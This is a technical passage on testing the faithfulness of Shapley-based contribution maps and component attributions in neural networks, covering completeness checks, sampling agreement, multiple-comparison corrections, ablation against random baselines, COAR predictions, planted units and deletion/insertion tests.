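*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, 2026) groups neurons by synergy, the extra effect they have in combination. In versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Pythia trained to rank search results, its groups had consistently higher synergy than those found by standard clustering. This is expected of a method that looks for synergy, but it suggests that clustering misses some of the cooperation between neurons. These models output a single score, so the synergy between two neurons is a single number. In a face generator, the synergy between two filters would be a whole picture, which an analyst would have to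 reduce to a number before forming groups.

Summing one unit's map over pixels gives an exact Shapley value for the region, but summing several units' maps doesn't give the value of the group as a single player. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 1 whenever at least one of three units is present, each unit gets 1/3, and two of them get a combined 2/3. If the analyst treats those two as one player, the game has two interchangeable players, and the pair gets 1/2. Removing the pair from the intact network changes nothing, because the third unit still produces the full brightness. A caption for a group's map should state whether it shows summed credits, the group's value as a single player, or the effect of removing the group.

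Fakhar and colleagues suggest reducing the contributions to a small set of "causal modes", patterns that many units share in different amounts. For the face generator, 20 patterns and each filter's weight on them would take up about 1% of the space of the full maps for one 64 by 64 face. This reduction is useful only if the 20 patterns reproduce the maps well, and it might lose a filter with an unusual but important effect.

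### Choosing between a map and a score

The form of the question usually settles the choice.

| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Which part of a face does a filter change? | A value for every pixel |
| When does a unit affect a forecast? | A value for every time step |
| Which word of an answer does a prompt word support? | A value for every answer token |
| How much does a filter brighten the mouth? | The map, added up over a fixed region |
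| Which units contribute most to accuracy? | One Shapley value per unit, with accuracy as the target |
| Which units can a smaller network do without? | A performance score, checked again after each round of removals |

A full map is most useful when the analyst doesn't know in advance what a unit affects. For example, a score that measures only the brightness of the mouth won't show that a filter also changes the hair.

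Ranking units and pruning them (removing units to make a network smaller) require a single number per unit, because maps don't put units in order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that researchers often judge rankings by the inclusion AUC, which is calculated by restoring players in order of rank and recording how quickly the target rises. This requires one target value at each step. The total size of a unit's map is a poor substitute for a performance score, because a large change in a logit can leave every answer the same, and a small change can switch the answer when two logits are nearly tied.

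Pruning needs a further check even with a performance score, because scores computed before pruning starts do not show when the last backup unit has been removed.

Fakhar and colleagues propose ranking units by their contributions to the output and to performance, then comparing the two lists. The same runs of the network can produce both lists. For each coalition, the program can add the change in the picture to one running total and the change in the score to another. The analyst has to choose any nonlinear scores before the runs start, because the program discards each picture to save memory and these scores cannot be calculated from the finished maps.

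## Which tests show that a contribution map is faithful?

A contribution map is faithful if it agrees with what the model does when someone changes the model's parts. You cannot tell this by looking at the map, because a map that shows a filter in a face generator contributing a mouth looks plausible whether or not the filter does so. A test is useful only if an unfaithful map would fail it, and almost any map would pass some of the common tests.

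### Completeness

To check completeness, an analyst adds up all the maps and compares the sum with the full output minus the null output. Maps from MSA pass automatically. Let P_k be the set of the first k units in an ordering, so that P_0 is empty and P_n is the whole network. The unit in position k receives the change v(P_k) − v(P_{k−1}), and these changes add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[v(P_k)-v(P_{k-1})\big]=v(P_n)-v(P_0)$$

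Every output between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The total is therefore correct after a single ordering, and averaging over more orderings doesn't change it.

The pixels in the three-pixel network have brightness a, a + b and max(a, b), so when a = 2 and b = 1, the output is (2, 3, 2). Very different contribution maps add up to this same output.

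| How the credit is divided | Map for a | Map for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (2, 2, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) | (2, 3, 2) |
| One ordering, with a first | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Equal split | (1, 1.5, 1) | (1, 1.5, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |
| One ordering, with a faulty run | (9, 9, 9) | (−7, −6, −7) | (2, 3, 2) |

The equal split gives b half of the first pixel, although b has no effect there. In the last row, the run with only a in place wrongly returned (9, 9, 9). This error raises a's map and lowers b's by the same amount, so the sum of the maps doesn't change.

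The completeness check catches some mistakes, such as leaving out a unit or averaging some units over more orderings than others. For Integrated Gradients, a gap can also show that the calculation used too few steps. But the check can't test how Hong and colleagues divide a neuron's output in DePass, because any shares that sum to 1 would pass. A method can also rank tokens well without completeness, as Jantsch and colleagues showed with LTP.

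In the time-series study by Fakhar and colleagues, the contributions had to add up to the network's output, whichever nodes got the credit. The researchers also ran the analysis without removing any nodes, and every contribution came out as zero. This control would have revealed a program whose output varied between identical runs, but any way of dividing the change gives zero when nothing changes. Both results are therefore evidence that the code works, but not that it credited the right nodes.

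Testing the ablation itself is a more useful check of the code. Huang wrote automatic tests that run on a small GPT-2 network before the main experiment and confirm that ablating a head sets only that head's values to zero, and that the output matches the original exactly once the ablation ends.

### Agreement between samples

Comparing maps from two halves of the orderings can reveal sampling error. A single correlation summarizes their agreement poorly because a few strong entries can dominate it. The table shows an invented filter and four pixels, with one map from each half.

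| Pixel | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the mouth | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Right side of the mouth | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Hair | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Background | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The values from the two halves of the orderings have a correlation above 0.99, but one half shows the filter brightening the hair and the other shows it darkening the hair. An analyst should therefore report the agreement for each element. Half the difference between the two values is a rough estimate of the standard error of their average, which gives 0.2 for the left side of the mouth and 0.3 for the hair. Dividing the orderings into 20 batches instead of two would make these estimates much more reliable.

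Weak entries cause the same problem when researchers compare attributions with ablations. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares tokens' Integrated Gradients scores with the measured effects of ablating those tokens in two language models. On ten randomly chosen responses per model, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests that this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise has more influence. A correlation based only on the strongest tokens would make the scores look more reliable than most of them are.

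Testing thousands of elements also produces many false positives. A common rule counts a contribution as real if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the true contribution is zero. If the generated faces measure 64 by 64 pixels, with three color values per pixel, a map has 12,288 elements, so a filter that does nothing would still seem to affect about 614 of them. For 1,987 such filters, the maps for one face would contain about 1.2 million false positives.

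The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.6 for one map and about 6.0 for all the maps of one face. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so a contribution that just reaches 1.96 needs about nine times as many orderings to reach 6.0.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and limits the expected share of false results among the elements that pass. If 2,000 elements pass at a limit of 5%, the analyst should expect no more than about 100 of them to be false. This guarantee requires the elements to be independent or related in certain ways, while the Bonferroni correction works however they are related. With enough orderings, a change in brightness too small to see will pass either correction, so passing does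 not show that a contribution is large enough to matter.

Agreement between the two halves of a sample can also be misleading when an effect is rare. Suppose a filter changes an eye in only one of every 1,000 orderings, because the change needs an unusual combination of other filters. A sample of 1,000 orderings has about a 37% chance of including none of these. If it includes none, both halves give a contribution of exactly zero, with a standard error of zero.

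Results can also vary with the choice of inputs. Huang split 200 copying examples in half and measured how much removing each of GPT-2's 144 heads mattered in each half. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.974, so the order of the heads hardly depended on the choice of examples. A statement about faces in general needs the same check, for example with 16 of the 32 generated faces in each half. But a program that removes the wrong part every time can also produce stable results.

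### Removing the units credited with a region

If a group of filters draws the mouth, removing those filters should change the mouth more than it changes the rest of the face, and more than removing other filters changes the mouth.

1. Mark the region on each face, then use some of the faces to find the filters with the most credit there.
2. Remove those filters together and generate other faces, which had no part in the selection.
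3. Measure the average absolute change inside the region and outside it.
4. Repeat the removal with many random groups of the same number of filters, preferably from the same layers.

The invented results in the next table show why the analyst needs both comparisons. Each group has 20 filters, and brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Filters removed | Change in the mouth | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
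| Group A, credited with the mouth | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Group B, also credited with the mouth | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random filters from the same layers | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both groups change the mouth four times as much as random filters do. But group B changes the rest of the face almost as much as the mouth, so it seems to damage the image generally. Measuring only the mouth would have hidden this difference.

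Matching the layers matters because units have larger effects in some layers than in others. Four of the five heads with the largest effects in Huang's experiment were in GPT-2's first two layers. On held-out examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for groups of five random heads and 0.051 for groups matched by layer. Huang left the selected heads out of the matched groups so that they could not raise those groups' average.

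To judge such a result, count how many of the B random groups, r, do at least as well as the selected one:

$$p=\frac{r+1}{B+1}$$

None of Huang's 1,000 random groups matched or beat the selected group, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The number of random groups limits how small p can be. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares selected attention heads with random heads for every group size up to half the heads in the model, which is more thorough than testing one size. But it draws only five random groups of each size and averages them. Even if the selected group beat all five, p would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 this way takes at least 19 random groups.

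Huang also removed the five heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so no run had all five missing. This is enough to test a ranking of single heads, but testing a group of filters requires removing them together, because one filter may compensate for the loss of another.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removed heads cumulatively, starting with those found most important in earlier interventions. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In the control condition, it reached zero only when almost all the heads were gone. This difference is strong evidence that the model needs the selected heads for the task, though it doesn't show what else they do.

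Dixit and colleagues removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked units separately and compared the effects on accuracy. In a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the largest contributions reduced accuracy to chance if the network had been trained with regularisation, and to 50% if it had not. Removing the other 160 did not reduce accuracy with regularisation and reduced it only slightly without. In Mixtral, they ranked the experts by their contributions to arithmetic, then tested the ranking on new problems from GSM8K. Removing the top 40 experts reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the bottom 70 reduced it by only 14%.

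These results show that the rankings contain information about performance. However, low-ranked units are a weak baseline, because the method identified them as unimportant. Removing random groups of 40 neurons or experts would show how much of the damage comes from losing any 40.

The evidence for the face generator is weaker because it consists of before-and-after pictures. Removing one group of filters turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned an open smile into a closed-lip one. It would be easy to add measurements inside and outside the region and to test the removal of random filters.

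The measure must also be able to show the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so removing a head could not lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so removing a head could make the model less confident without changing an answer. Log-probability changed in both cases. Images can have the same problem, because an ablation can't darken a pixel that is already black.

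A correct map can fail this test when units have backups. In the three-pixel network, removing b doesn't change the third pixel, even though b's credit there is 0.5. The analyst would have to remove both b and its backup to see the effect.

### Predicting ablations that the map has not seen

A set of maps also makes a prediction for every coalition. Start with the null output and add the maps of the units still in place:

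$$\hat v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

Here φ_i is the map of unit i, and v̂(S) is the predicted output for coalition S. The analyst then runs the network with the units in S and compares the predicted and real outputs pixel by pixel. In the three-pixel network, this comparison distinguishes three sets of maps that all passed the completeness check.

| Source | a alone | b alone | Total squared error |
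|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | |
| Shapley values | (2, 2, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| One ordering, with a first | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Equal split | (1, 1.5, 1) | (1, 1.5, 1) | 3.5 |

The equal split does worst, and the Shapley values do best. The Shapley values are still wrong at the third pixel, where they predict a brightness of 0.5 for b alone but the network produces 1. No additive map could get every case right at this pixel, because a alone gives 2 and b alone gives 1, which add up to 3, while the intact network produces only 2. The size of the remaining error therefore shows how strongly the units interact, if the maps contain little sampling error.

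An MSA calculation can include this test without extra runs. With 1,000 orderings of the 1,987 filters, the program could compute the maps from the first 900 and check them against the outputs from the last 100, which would give almost 200,000 test pictures. Dixit and colleagues report no such predictions for the face generator.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), a method for predicting a model's output when some of its components are removed. COAR removes many random groups of components, records the output each time, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per component. The output is a single number, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The paper applies COAR to three image classifiers.

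| Classifier | Components | Share removed in each run | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

When new random groups of filters were removed from ResNet-50, the outputs predicted from COAR's coefficients had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs. The best of four simpler methods, adding up the effects of removing each filter alone, reached 0.34. Two methods based on Integrated Gradients had low correlations on all three classifiers. For ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the test groups contained 10% of the filters, as in the training runs. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

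A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation between ablated networks. Interactions and imprecise coefficients may each account for some of the rest. Fitting the model to more groups would help separate the two, because only the error from imprecise coefficients would shrink. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right scale. It would be the same if every coefficient were ten times too large, so a test of a contribution map should also report the size of the errors.

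COAR could produce maps as well as single scores by fitting a separate regression for each pixel to the same ablated runs. These maps would measure something different from Shapley Modes, because COAR's coefficients describe networks with 5% or 10% of their components missing, while Shapley values also cover networks missing nearly all of them. COAR's coefficients should usually be better at predicting the effect of a small ablation.

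In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to models that answer questions about images. They estimated how much each attention head contributes by carrying information from the image to the text. They first blocked one head at a time, but the effects were small. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the logit. They then blocked random groups of heads and fitted a linear model, as in COAR. In all ten vision–language models they studied, the average R² was above 0.77 and the correlation above 0.88.

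These figures are higher than Shah and colleagues', but the two studies are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues used average values to replace only the image information that a head reads, whereas Shah and colleagues set whole filters to zero. Kim and colleagues' milder intervention may cause fewer interactions, so its effects may be easier to predict with a sum.

Many researchers check only the effects of removing single components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores components by how strongly they affect later parts of a language model, then compares the scores with the damage from removing each component. Across five models, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on later MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on later attention. The agreement is good, but rank correlation compares only the order of the components. Single removals also can't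 show whether the sum of several components' scores predicts the effect of removing them together.

The maps may predict ablation results very well even when the ablation is faulty, for example when a program removes the wrong part of the network in both the training and test runs.

### Random weights, known answers and other replacements

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers shows which patterns in a map don't depend on training. This test is most useful for input heat maps, because a method that mainly traces the edges in a photograph would produce a recognisable dog even for a classifier that has learned nothing about dogs. MSA is less likely to fail this way because it computes its maps by running the network, so changing the weights changes the maps. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that MSA's maps of the trained network are accurate.

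Testing with random weights is more useful for checking general claims, such as the finding that the face generator's early filters contribute large features and its later ones contribute edges and textures. Some of this pattern may come from the architecture. Later layers enlarge the first layer's output, so a first-layer filter could affect a broad area with almost any weights. Computing the same maps for an untrained generator would show how much of the pattern comes from learning.

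Networks with known answers test whether a map assigns credit correctly. The simplest have so few units that a program can run every coalition. Ten units have only 1,024 coalitions, so an analyst can compare the exact maps with the sampled ones. The sine-wave examples of Fakhar and colleagues also had known answers when the neuron only added the waves or doubled the sum. But single ablations would have given the right answer there too, because the waves did not interact. The max pixel in the small network is a harder case because Shapley values and single ablations give different results for it.

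In a large network, an analyst can plant units whose maps must have certain properties. For example, if all of a filter's outgoing weights are zero, its map must be exactly zero at every pixel. The faulty program that Huang found would probably fail this test, because it would have deleted other heads' contributions when "removing" an idle head.

Another test replaces a filter with two identical copies and halves each copy's outgoing weights. The network's output stays the same, and the copies must have equal Shapley values by symmetry, so any difference between their estimated maps is sampling error. Planted units are good for testing the code and the sampling, but they are simpler than the units a network learns in training.

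Shah and colleagues tested COAR with a planted behaviour instead of planted units. They trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs and added a blue square to half of the training images of airplanes. The network learned to associate the square with airplanes, so adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used COAR's coefficients for ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters to remove. Removing these filters raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than one percentage point.

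This is convincing evidence that COAR found filters that the trigger depended on. Shah and colleagues knew what behaviour they had planted but not which filters produced it, so they couldn't tell from the experiment whether COAR found all of them or credited each one correctly. In another experiment, they removed eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters to make it forget chain-link fences. Accuracy on fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

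Repeating an analysis with a different replacement value shows which conclusions depend on that choice. In the three-pixel network, one such change reversed the sign of a's whole map, so the analysis supports the conclusion that a affects every pixel but not that it brightens them. Huang used only zero ablation and lists mean and resample ablation as checks still to run. Shah and colleagues report that COAR also works with other ablation methods, meaning that it can predict the effects of each one. The credit it gives each filter may still differ between methods.

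Other choices in a value function also need to be tested. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output layer after each ablation. They argue that this did not affect the relationship between activity and contribution, because the pattern held with 50 other random seeds. But different seeds test whether the result depends on one network's random connections. Testing the effect of retraining requires results without it, which they show in their supplement.

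### Deletion and insertion tests for inputs

Researchers usually test input attributions by how they rank the inputs. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked inputs first and measures how quickly the target falls. An insertion test starts with the inputs removed and restores the highest-ranked ones first. Researchers plot the target at each step and summarise the result as the area under the curve. A good ranking gives a small area in a deletion test and a large one in an insertion test.

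The insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting results for the same attribution. Suppose a film review contains "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough to make a model certain that the review is positive. The Shapley values correctly give the two words equal credit. This attribution scores highly on the insertion test because restoring either word makes the model certain again. The deletion test scores it poorly at first, since the model stays certain when only one of the words is removed.

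Kim and colleagues found this pattern with attention heads. They scaled the logit so that it was 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked. They then counted how many heads they had to restore, in order of their coefficients, to raise the logit above 0.8, and how many of the top heads they had to block to bring it below 0.2. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. They explain this by redundancy, since other heads can replace the blocked ones. They call the deletion test "completeness", which here does not refer to contributions adding up.

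Jantsch and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the average percentage of the intact model's probability that remained after they erased the top tokens or kept only the top tokens.

| Method | Factual sentences, top tokens erased (lower is better) | Factual sentences, only top tokens kept (higher is better) | Film reviews, top tokens erased (lower is better) | Film reviews, only top tokens kept (higher is better) |
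|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.79 | 33.88 | 69.34 | 99.51 |
| Attention in the last layer | 5.26 | 24.83 | 79.68 | 91.57 |
| DePass | 9.17 | 25.45 | 85.49 | 69.65 |
| Random ranking | 14.22 | 22.78 | 84.44 | 85.93 |

On the factual sentences, attention in the last layer does best in the deletion test, but LTP is clearly ahead in the insertion test. On the film reviews, DePass is about as good as a random ranking in the deletion test and much worse in the insertion test. Jantsch and colleagues also add the two test results into one score, which hides that almost all of DePass's poor result comes from insertion.

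Hong and colleagues got the opposite result from the two tests. On Llama-2-13B, DePass did much better than other methods in deletion, but all the methods had similar results in insertion. Their partial explanation is that most methods keep the essential tokens. The two studies also removed tokens in different ways. Both ways give the model unusual text, and its response to that text affects the score.

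These tests are therefore more reliable for comparing methods under one fixed procedure than for showing that a method is faithful. They need a random ranking as a baseline, and a method that does better on only one of the two tests should not count as better. They also check only the order of the inputs, not the amount of credit each receives, so doubling the credit of the highest-ranked token would leave both curves unchanged.

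Deletion and insertion are also limited for contribution maps because each curve follows only one target, such as the brightness of the mouth, and the ranking may be different for another, such as the hair. Predicting the effects of unseen ablations tests the size and sign of every element in the map at once.

### What each test can detect and miss

| Test | A failure it can detect | A failure it can miss |
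|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A unit missing from the sum | Credit that went to the wrong unit |
| Running the analysis without ablation | Outputs that vary between identical runs | Any wrong division of the credit |
| Agreement between sets of orderings, element by element | Too few orderings | A rare effect, or a mistake in every run |
| Correction for many elements | Contributions that appear by chance | A real contribution too faint to pass |
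| Targeted ablation with random groups | Units that don't affect the region, or that damage everything | A unit whose backup hides its loss |
| Prediction of unseen ablations | Wrong amounts, and interactions between units | A faulty ablation that is the same in every run |
| Random weights | Patterns that come from the architecture or the input | Wrong credit in the trained network |
| Planted units with known properties | Faulty ablation code and sampling error | Errors that arise only with complex, learned units |
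| Another replacement | Conclusions that depend on the replacement | Errors common to all the replacements |
| Deletion and insertion | A poor ranking of inputs for one target | Wrong amounts, and effects on other outputs |
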